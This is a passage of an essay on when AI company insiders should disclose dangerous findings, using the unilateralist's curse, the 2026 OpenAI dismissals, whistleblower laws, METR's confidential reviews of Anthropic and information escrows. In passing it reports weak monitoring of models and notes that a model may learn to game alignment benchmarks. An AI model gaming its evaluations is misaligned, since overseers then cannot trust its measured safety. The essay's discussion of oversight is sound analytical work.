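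Removing the details doesn't remove an idea hazard, so managers who still object may be worried about criminals learning that the attack is possible. A confidential report to a regulator carries little of that risk. If the company resists even that and still calls the finding an information hazard, the tester has some reason to think the company is worried about something else.

Signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter accused the companies of this kind of conflict. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their own companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both belonged to the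 company, so neither answered the complaint that staff could raise concerns only with the company they were about.

Governments have the same conflict of interest. In 1971 Erwin Griswold, the US solicitor general, argued before the Supreme Court that newspapers should stop publishing the Pentagon Papers because publication endangered national security. The Court ruled against him. In 1989 he wrote in the *Washington Post* that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. He added that officials who classify documents mostly worry about embarrassment to the government.

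Griswold is a strong witness because he had made the opposite case himself, presumably in good faith. But his admission concerns one set of documents, most of which described decisions several years old. Ellsberg had also kept back the volumes on peace negotiations, and his restraint may partly explain the absence of harm. A list of working exploits would have been more dangerous on the day of release than a history of the war.

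### The employer's case

Managers often know things that would change an employee's mind. They may have already briefed the government, or they may know that a supplier will ship a repair in ten days and that an earlier warning would only alert attackers. Suppose this extra knowledge makes a manager's typical error half as large as an employee's. If a disclosure's V* is +1 or −1, a fair manager would misjudge it 2.3% of the time, compared with 15.9% for an employee, so it would clearly make sense to defer to her.

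A conflict of interest can cancel that advantage. If the same manager is biased against disclosure by three-quarters of a unit, she will almost never approve a harmful disclosure, but she will refuse a good one about 31% of the time. If good and harmful disclosures are equally common, she is wrong about as often as the less informed employee. The tester therefore has to weigh how much more her managers know against how much their interests bias them, and she can observe neither directly.

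Leaks can also damage safety work inside the company. When the 2024 letter appeared, Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, called it "a massive crack" in the trust that safety work depends on, TIME reported. He wrote that his colleagues needed to know that safety staff would keep their confidences. Managers who expect safety staff to go public may show them fewer plans and test results. That would leave fewer people able to leak a dangerous record, but also fewer able to notice that a model was dangerous. Achiam's argument is weaker if managers ignore what they are told in confidence, and TIME added that it depends in part on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly.

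Competitors and thieves also want what insiders know. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company with that experience will be suspicious of any unofficial channel, even one an honest employee uses to reach an honest evaluator. The suspicion has some basis, because an employee who sends documents to one trusted person can't control where they go next.

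Finally, an insider who discloses alone faces fewer checks than her employer does. A board can remove a chief executive, customers can sue a company and regulators can fine it. Nobody appoints the insider to make this decision or reviews it beforehand, and if she leaks anonymously, nobody can hold her to account afterwards. Her employer can punish her if it identifies her, but the punishment would be for breaking its rules, whether or not she harmed the public.

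This objection would be stronger if outsiders could hold the companies to account without knowing what insiders know. William Saunders told TIME in 2024 that accountability requires people to be able to share information about what an organisation has done wrong. He also complained that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on every body that might have overseen him, including the board and the safety committee. By then, OpenAI's new board had expressed full confidence in Altman after a law firm's investigation. To judge whether Saunders or the board was right, an outsider would have needed the kind of information that confidentiality agreements cover.

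### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

The same difficulty arose when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October 2026, and OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways" with three people but did not name them. In a statement carried in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

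The word "sensitive" was therefore OpenAI's own. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three allegedly gave company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). OpenAI did not name the group or say what kind of information was involved.

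News reports disagreed about whether all three were safety researchers. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, followed the *Wall Street Journal* in saying they were. Bloomberg counted two safety researchers and a research programme manager. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) said "at least two" of them worked on safety and alignment. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, identified Wang as a programme manager on the safety team.

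In their letter, Korbak and colleagues call themselves "safety and alignment employees". They write that Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three seem to have worked on safety, so the reports differ mainly over whether to call a programme manager a researcher.

The two sides give incompatible reasons for the dismissals. Huo reported that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. One of OpenAI's research leaders wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. On 9 October OpenAI also said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

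Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. Balesni understood his exit call to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies this and invited OpenAI to send him any specific concerns. Wang says the reason she heard was her access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access. METR, which might have known what Korbak sent it, declined to comment on the firings.

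Later in October, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also to protect discussions about security in case they lose a phone, so the setting alone does not show what the messages contained.

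The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, though Balesni says he shared materials after removing the sensitive details. Both sides could be sincere if OpenAI considered the remaining material confidential and he did not.

Even if the three broke a rule, that would not show whether the information could have hurt anyone outside OpenAI, and the company's statements address only the rule. Details of how a system is built can be valuable to competitors. Some might help rivals build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor, which would endanger the public. An evaluator may also need the same details to find out whether monitors still work. A single document could therefore be a trade secret, an information hazard and evidence of a risk, and each would be a fair reason to call it "sensitive".

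If their account is accurate, the three were not lone insiders who defied a group. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni coordinated his outside contacts with board members and senior executives, whom he understood to support the work. Korbak was dealing with an evaluator that OpenAI had invited in, under policies the company was still writing. They complain that if conduct that was normal one month is a reason for dismissal the next, everyone left at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Insiders who want to defer to their employer's rules need to know what those rules are.

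OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, and Aschenbrenner later said he was fired after sharing a safety document with outside researchers, according to Riley. In that case too, the public learned of the company's allegation before it learned what he had shared.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. Outsiders would need the answers to tell whether OpenAI was protecting the public, its trade secrets or its reputation. So far, the company has investigated the three, judged them and described the evidence, and nobody independent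 has published an assessment of that evidence.

### Groups that are already powerful

OpenAI's staff are left with a strong reason to conform, and Bostrom and colleagues saw a danger in conformity itself. Using the example of a mafia cartel, they argued that if someone thinks widening gaps in power is bad for the world, that person has a reason to oppose anything that makes it easier for the powerful to coordinate internally.

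An AI company differs from a cartel in that its products are legal and its staff may be right that a secret is dangerous. But like the cartel, it can keep a secret only if each of the hundred people who know it cooperates. If they all adopt the principle of conformity, the company's control over the information becomes much firmer. The grid operators and their customers gain nothing comparable, because they don't know there is anything to coordinate about.

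The gain in power also depends on who applies the principle. If employees deferred to one another before disclosing anything, while their managers deferred to nobody before training a more dangerous model, the company would keep taking risks as freely as before, and the public would hear about fewer of them. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare correcting only one of two opposing biases to putting a new boot on the left foot and keeping an old moccasin on the right, a local improvement that makes things worse overall.

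### The curse among companies

Managers who ask their staff not to act alone often decide unilaterally to train a more powerful model. Competing AI companies are in much the same position as the twenty nations in another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, where nineteen decide against cooling the planet and one goes ahead.

Suppose five companies could each train the same model, which would do more harm than good (V* = −1), and each wants what is best for the world. If they judge independently, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one trains it. The company that goes ahead is the one with the most favourable estimate, and the highest of five estimates is on average about 1.2 units too high.

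That company's staff are then the ones with something to disclose, and the company's rules determine whether they may disclose it. Suppose its offices underrate a warning about the model by as much as the company underrated the danger. All five would approve a warning with V* = +1 only about 2% of the time, and even a majority vote would block it about 62% of the time. In practice, the offices may not fully share the company's error, since a safety office can be more worried than the chief executive. But an insider at the company that went first should expect its judgment of the danger to be worse than a typical competitor's, even if its people are just as able.

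Competition adds to the problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be safer if they slowed down together. Companies in that position would race even if they agreed about the danger. The unilateralist's curse can occur without competition, because one company that underestimates the danger is enough. AI companies face both problems, and the remedy for one may not work for the other.

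Information helps most with the curse. If an insider's disclosure let all five companies see the same worrying test results and halved their errors, the chance that at least one of them trained the harmful model would fall from 57.8% to 10.9%. Disclosure would do less about the prisoner's dilemma, since a company that already knows the risk still fears falling behind, but it can give a government grounds to impose the same limit on every company. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for roughly that, and Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

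A warning that stays inside the company can't do either of these things. According to the House Democrats, who cited the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Their answer was that only quick testing would keep the releases on schedule. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the warnings. Nobody can know whether an outside evaluator or a regulator would have acted on them. But the two employees had left the decision to executives who were already inclined to go ahead, and the public heard about their concern only after the breach.

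An insider's disclosure can therefore act as a check on the most optimistic company. This check is imperfect because the curse also operates among the insiders, and the one who discloses is likely to be among the most alarmed. She will tend to overestimate the danger and the company to underestimate it, but the two errors won't necessarily cancel out. If she overestimates the danger and a regulator investigates for a month before finding little, the harm is limited to a month of the regulator's time and some delay. If she publishes the exploits, she causes a second harm in addition to the company's.

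Some disclosures would also let more companies make the original mistake. Suppose she leaks how the company built the model to prove that it is dangerous, and five more companies can now build one. At V* = −1, the chance that at least one of the ten trains a harmful model rises from 57.8% to 82%, and at V* = −2 it rises from 10.9% to 21%. An insider who wants to restrain the race therefore has good reason to tell regulators what the model did without revealing to anyone how to build one.

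## Procedures that share the decision without giving it to the employer

An insider who wants a regulator to know what a model did can share the decision to disclose without giving it to her employer. She can report through legally protected channels, ask an independent adviser, rely on an outside evaluator with confidential access, or use an escrow, in which a trusted agent keeps reports sealed until enough people have filed one.

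| Procedure | Whose judgment decides | Who can block | How far the information travels | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal channels | An official's, once somebody reports | The official, unless the law then lets the insider go public | To a government office | Officials are slow or don't understand the report |
| Independent adviser | The insider's | Nobody | Hardly at all | The most confident insiders don't ask |
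| Outside evaluator | The evaluator's, on evidence from the company | The company, by veto or redaction | To a small team, which publishes its conclusions | The company leaves out what matters |
| Escrow | That of several insiders, each filing separately | Colleagues who decline to file | To the agent, then to an agreed recipient | Few people know the secret, or filers recruit one another |

### Reporting in steps

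Whistleblower laws usually distinguish reports to the employer, reports to the authorities and public disclosure. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) defines public disclosure as disclosure to anyone other than the employer and the relevant government bodies. By that definition, a confidential talk with an outside evaluator is in the same category as a leak to a newspaper.

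Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that more than 70% of people who report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission first raised the matter inside their company.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, makes only part of this order compulsory. Under it, governments should encourage an insider to try her employer first, but she may go straight to the authorities. The directive protects her for going public if she has already reported to the authorities and they have not acted properly within three months, or six in complex cases. It also protects her if she reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger, that the authorities would retaliate against her, or that they are unlikely to deal with the problem.

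She needs reasonable grounds to think her information was true when she reported it, so an honest mistake doesn't remove her protection. The information must also concern a breach of EU law. Koch expected the directive to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. The power-grid company has not yet released its model and may not have breached anything.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also covers some dangers that break no law. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes an earlier draft, which required a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people or causing a billion dollars in damage. The harm also had to occur in one of four ways, such as through a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. A model that gave terrorists excellent help with conventional explosives would not have met the test.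 The final law lowers the threshold to 50 people, but protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

The testers at the power-grid company probably have that protection. The engineer who used to work for an electricity company may not, despite knowing more about grids than anyone else there. Even a tester's protection could be disputed, because the final law refers to cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and this model attacks when a user tells it to.

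Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it has not become law. It would protect reports of lawbreaking and of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Wilson and colleagues, who support the bill, want a whistleblower law to let insiders share trade secrets with oversight bodies but not with the public.

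| Law | Who may receive the report | What the insider must reasonably believe | Does it cover an honest mistake? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employer or authorities, and the public in limited cases | The information is true and concerns a breach of EU law | Yes | In force, with cover for AI Act breaches due from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Certain people in the company, the state attorney general, federal authorities | The company's activities pose a catastrophic risk, or it has broken the act | Yes, for staff with safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
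| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employer, federal officials, Congress | The company has broken federal law or failed to respond to a serious danger | Yes | Bill |

A California working group seemed to suggest a worse test than the ones lawmakers wrote, protecting reports of risky conduct only if the conduct broke the company's own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. It would also have let the employer decide which reports the law protected.

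All three laws protect a reasonable insider who is wrong about the danger. But the hundred employees at the power-grid company agree about the danger and disagree about whether telling people would help. An employee who greatly overrates the value of disclosure can meet the laws' requirements as easily as her most careful colleague, so the requirements do little to counter the unilateralist's curse.

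The limits on who may receive a report help much more. Suppose any of the hundred employees may report to one official, who then decides whether to issue a warning and whose errors are as large as theirs. If the warning would be harmful (V* = −2), somebody reports 90% of the time, but the official approves only 2.3% of those reports, so the warning goes out about 2% of the time. If the warning would do good (V* = +1) but pressure lowers every employee's estimate by two units, somebody will still almost certainly report, and an official who doesn't share that bias will issue the warning 84% of the time. A majority vote among the staff would almost never approve it.

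This assumes that the official reads and understands the report. None of the insiders who answered AIWI's survey was confident of that. Bullock and Arnold therefore recommend a designated government hotline or office with procedures for handling AI disclosures securely, which would also reassure companies worried about their trade secrets.

Legal protection can also come too late. Wilson and colleagues report that the US labour department took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing. They propose letting whistleblowers take their cases to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days.

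The EU lets an insider go public if officials do nothing about a report, but this partly brings the curse back. The office may have done nothing because it thought a warning would be harmful, or because nobody read the report. The employee most inclined to believe that nobody read it will be the one who publishes. The exception for imminent danger has the same weakness, because it lets the most alarmed person skip the authorities.

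Trade-secret law leaves another gap. Since 2016 the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the power-grid company has broken no law, the tester can't count on that immunity when she hands over the test record. She would be safer describing the result without explaining how the model achieved it. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting the public release of details about dangerous capabilities could help people reproduce those capabilities.

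### Advice without the secret

An insider may want a second opinion before she reports to anyone. In late 2024 AIWI launched Third Opinion, a service it developed with one of the OpenAI whistleblowers. An insider contacts AIWI through an anonymous tool that runs on the Tor network, which hides where a message comes from. AIWI then helps her find independent experts and question them without sharing confidential information or naming her employer.

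AIWI can also put her in touch with organisations that offer free legal help. She can often tell a lawyer more than she can tell an expert, because legal privilege covers what clients tell their lawyers.

The tester could ask such an expert the same narrow question about repair times that she might ask a friend at an electricity company. The expert wouldn't know where she works, so he would be less likely than the friend to guess why she was asking.

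Suppose each of the hundred employees got a second, independent estimate of V* as reliable as her own and acted on the average of the two. At V* = −2, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 90% to 21%. It would fall further, to about 9%, if they all consulted the same expert, because a hundred separate advisers are more likely to include one who is badly wrong. But a single expert who was badly wrong could mislead everyone at once.

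In practice the benefit would be smaller. An adviser who doesn't know the secret can correct her beliefs about repair times, but he can't estimate V*. If she has misread the test record, her conclusion will still be wrong even though his answer is sound.

The people who most need advice may be the least likely to ask for it. The insiders who told AIWI they doubted their own judgment are likely to use such a service, but an employee who is certain the public must know immediately has less reason to wait for an expert. If only half of the hundred sought a second estimate and the rest acted on their own, the chance of a harmful release would still be 72%.

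### Evaluators with confidential access

An outside evaluator can see the evidence that an adviser can't. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had read the company's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one.

They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

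An outsider who had read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. Without a reviewer, an employee who wanted to correct that impression might have had to leak the examples. Because METR had read the examples with the company's permission, the public could learn what they implied without any employee breaking a promise.

Anthropic still had considerable control, since it could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. But the public would not have seen a vetoed review, so the reviews published under such terms are only those a company was willing to allow.

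The terms changed in November, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster.

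METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers of the table know that important evidence is missing. The power-grid company's staff could not say this publicly about their own test record. Readers can't check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or spared Anthropic embarrassment, but METR saw the material and could object if Anthropic gave a false reason.

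The same access let METR compare what Anthropic had said in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

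An evaluator's judgment also has limits. METR noted that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and a model that does well on alignment benchmarks may have learned in training to game them. Replacing the company's judgment with METR's removes much of the conflict of interest, but the public still has to trust a judgment based on evidence it can't see.

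An evaluator also sees only what the company chooses to show. The October reviewers worked from one document. If the power-grid company gave a reviewer a summary that omitted the test, she would not know to ask about it. An insider could help a great deal by telling her which test record to request, and the secret would reach only an evaluator entitled to it. The insider would be safe only if company rules clearly allowed the conversation. After the dismissals at OpenAI, few employees would rely on an informal understanding.

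### Sealed reports

The hundred employees could also pool their judgments without meeting. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed that a person with a sensitive allegation give it to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions set in advance. For sexual harassment, the condition might be that the intermediary receives at least one more allegation against the same person.

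The intermediary must be trustworthy but has almost nothing to decide. The economist Thomas Schelling described a Denver addiction clinic where a patient could write a letter confessing to cocaine use. A doctor, for example, might address it to the state medical board. The clinic kept the letter in a safe and mailed it only if a random test showed that the patient had used the drug again.

Ayres and Unkovic wanted to help the first person to come forward. Someone who accuses a harasser alone may face attacks on her character, and can't tell whether he has had other victims who would support her. If she uses an escrow, her allegation stays sealed unless somebody else accuses him too. Because she won't know whether her allegation is the first or the one that triggers release, investigators have less cause to suspect her of copying an earlier accusation. If several people independently describe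 the same behaviour, their accounts support one another.

An American nonprofit, Callisto, later offered such a matching system to students who had experienced sexual assault. Ayres and Unkovic thought escrows could also help whistleblowers in companies and governments, and Boeing's experience suggests why. Wilson and colleagues report that ten more employees went public after the death of Joshua Dean, a Boeing whistleblower. They had not known of one another, so nobody had been able to give a full account of the company's failings.

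An escrow could reduce the danger of speaking first, so frightened AI insiders may be more willing to report. It could also prevent one employee with an unusually favourable estimate of disclosure's value from deciding for everyone.

Suppose N people know about the finding and the escrow opens after k reports. Each person files if she estimates that disclosure would do good. If p is the probability that she does, the probability of release is

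P = 1 − Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N − j), summed from j = 0 to k − 1

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from N. With k = 1 the formula gives the same result as the ordinary curse, because one report is enough.

At V* = −2, there is still a 90% chance that at least one of the hundred employees wrongly files, but only about an 8% chance that five or more do.

Now suppose disclosure would do good (V* = +1), but pressure lowers everyone's estimate by two units. About sixteen of the hundred will still file, so with k = 5 the escrow opens more than 99.9% of the time, although a majority vote would almost always block the disclosure.

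| Reports needed, out of 100 people | Harmful, V* = −2 | Harmful, V* = −1 | Good, V* = +1, with a shared bias of two units | Good, V* = +1, with a shared bias of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 67% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 97% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | almost never | 1.2% | 1.2% | over 99.9% |

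Requiring five reports would not stop a harmful disclosure with V* = −1, because about sixteen employees would file for it, just as they would for the good disclosure that pressure made look bad. No threshold k can separate these two cases, so whoever designs the escrow has to judge how strong the pressure is. Requiring 25 reports works very well if the pressure is about one unit, but would block nearly every good disclosure of this size if it is about two.

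The number of approvals required, k, determines whose estimate decides the outcome. With k = 1, the deciding estimate is the most favourable of the hundred, typically about 2.5 units too high. With k = 5, it is the fifth most favourable, about 1.7 units too high. With k around 50, the result is close to a majority vote, and with k = 100, a single refusal can block disclosure.

An employee who assumes that her choice will determine the outcome can also trust her own judgment more under an escrow. When anyone can publish alone, she has to assume that all ninety-nine colleagues decided against publishing. If the escrow needs five reports, hers matters only if four colleagues have already filed. The other ninety-five have not filed, so she should still discount her estimate, but by less than if anyone could publish alone.

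### When few people know, or filers recruit one another

An escrow that works well for a hundred people can be nearly useless for ten. Suppose only ten employees know about the power-grid finding, disclosure would do good, and pressure again lowers their estimates by two units. On average, fewer than two will file, and the chance of reaching the five reports needed to open the escrow is about 1.3%. If only four people know, the escrow can never open, even if all four file.

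Lowering k helps, but much less in a small group. With five people and k = 2, a harmful disclosure with V* = −2 gets out only 0.5% of the time. A good one gets out 99.7% of the time if the five judge without bias, but only 18% of the time under a bias of two units. Under the same bias, the good disclosure would get out 57.8% of the time if any of the five could act alone.

Ayres and Unkovic expect escrows to work best when people underreport real wrongdoing and more than one person is likely to know about it. A hundred people may learn of a dangerous test result, but far fewer will know that three executives agreed to ignore it. An escrow would therefore suit a warning about the result much better than a complaint about the executives.

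N has to count only people who know the escrow exists and would use it. Many insiders don't even know their own company's whistleblowing policy. If only ten of the hundred employees had heard of the escrow, they would have the same 1.3% chance of releasing the good disclosure. An agent who receives three reports can't tell whether the other ninety-seven employees disagreed or never learned they could file.

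Some reports may never leave the escrow. Ayres and Unkovic call these reports orphaned, and worry that an escrow could do harm by attracting people who would otherwise have complained openly. The delay could matter for the power grid, because a tester who would have called a regulator might instead file a sealed report and wait for colleagues to file theirs while an attacker finds the same weaknesses.

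They therefore want anyone who files to keep the right to complain on her own. This seems clearly right for harassment, but for exploit details it removes some of the protection against mistaken disclosure. An employee who filed, heard nothing and then posted the test record would be acting on her own estimate, much like someone who voted on whether to disclose and then ignored the result. An escrow for AI insiders could let her take her report to a regulator at any time without encouraging her to publish it.

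The five-report rule also depends on filers deciding separately. Suppose the hundred employees work in twenty teams of five, and anyone convinced that publication is right can persuade the other four members of her team to file. One convinced person is then enough to produce five reports, and at V* = −2 the chance of a harmful release goes back to 90%. The recipient would be worse off than before, because the five reports would look like five independent judgments.

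Filers who have read the same misleading briefing tend to make the same mistake. If half the variance in filers' errors comes from a shared source like this, the chance of five mistaken reports rises from 8% to about 13%. Shared errors reduce the danger when one person can act alone, but they increase it here because several people are more likely to be wrong together.

The agent can limit persuasion by telling nobody how many reports have arrived. An employee who learned that four colleagues had filed could recruit a friend to reach the required number, or might stop trusting her own doubts. Ayres and Unkovic point out that the secrecy that protects against copycats fails if people collude. The agent could also ask each filer what evidence she had seen firsthand and count reports separately only if they rested on different evidence. That condition would be harder to meet in an AI company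 than in a harassment case, because the hundred employees all know about the same test, while each victim describes her own experience.

Sending the reports to an official instead of the public would make these failures less harmful. If five reports open the escrow and an official with typical errors then decides, a harmful warning with V* = −2 goes out 0.2% of the time. A good warning that pressure made look bad goes out 84% of the time, and the official's mistakes account for almost all the cases in which it doesn't. If the filers have recruited one another, the chance of a harmful warning rises only to about 2%, because the official can still reject it.

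### Each recipient can also publish

Giving the test record to officials, evaluators or escrow staff increases the number of people who can publish it, as giving it to journalists does. Suppose all hundred employees had discounted their own judgment properly, so that the chance of a harmful release (V* = −2) was 0.04%. If they then gave the record to twenty such recipients who each acted on their own estimates, the chance would rise to 37%.

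Confidentiality rules would deter most of them, but if even two of the twenty seriously considered publishing, the chance would be 4.5%, far higher than the risk from the hundred careful employees. An insider should therefore pay as much attention to how many people in an office will read her report as to the office's reputation.

Information can also leak from a recipient that never decided to disclose it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and tried in May to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An organisation that holds confidential findings from several AI companies would be an especially attractive target.

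The procedures differ in how much information they require. An official may need the test result but not the exploit, while an evaluator checking the result needs most of the record. An escrow agent needs the least, because each employee could file only the number of the test report and a statement that grid operators should hear about it. A thief who broke into the escrow would learn that people were worried about a numbered document, but not what was in it.
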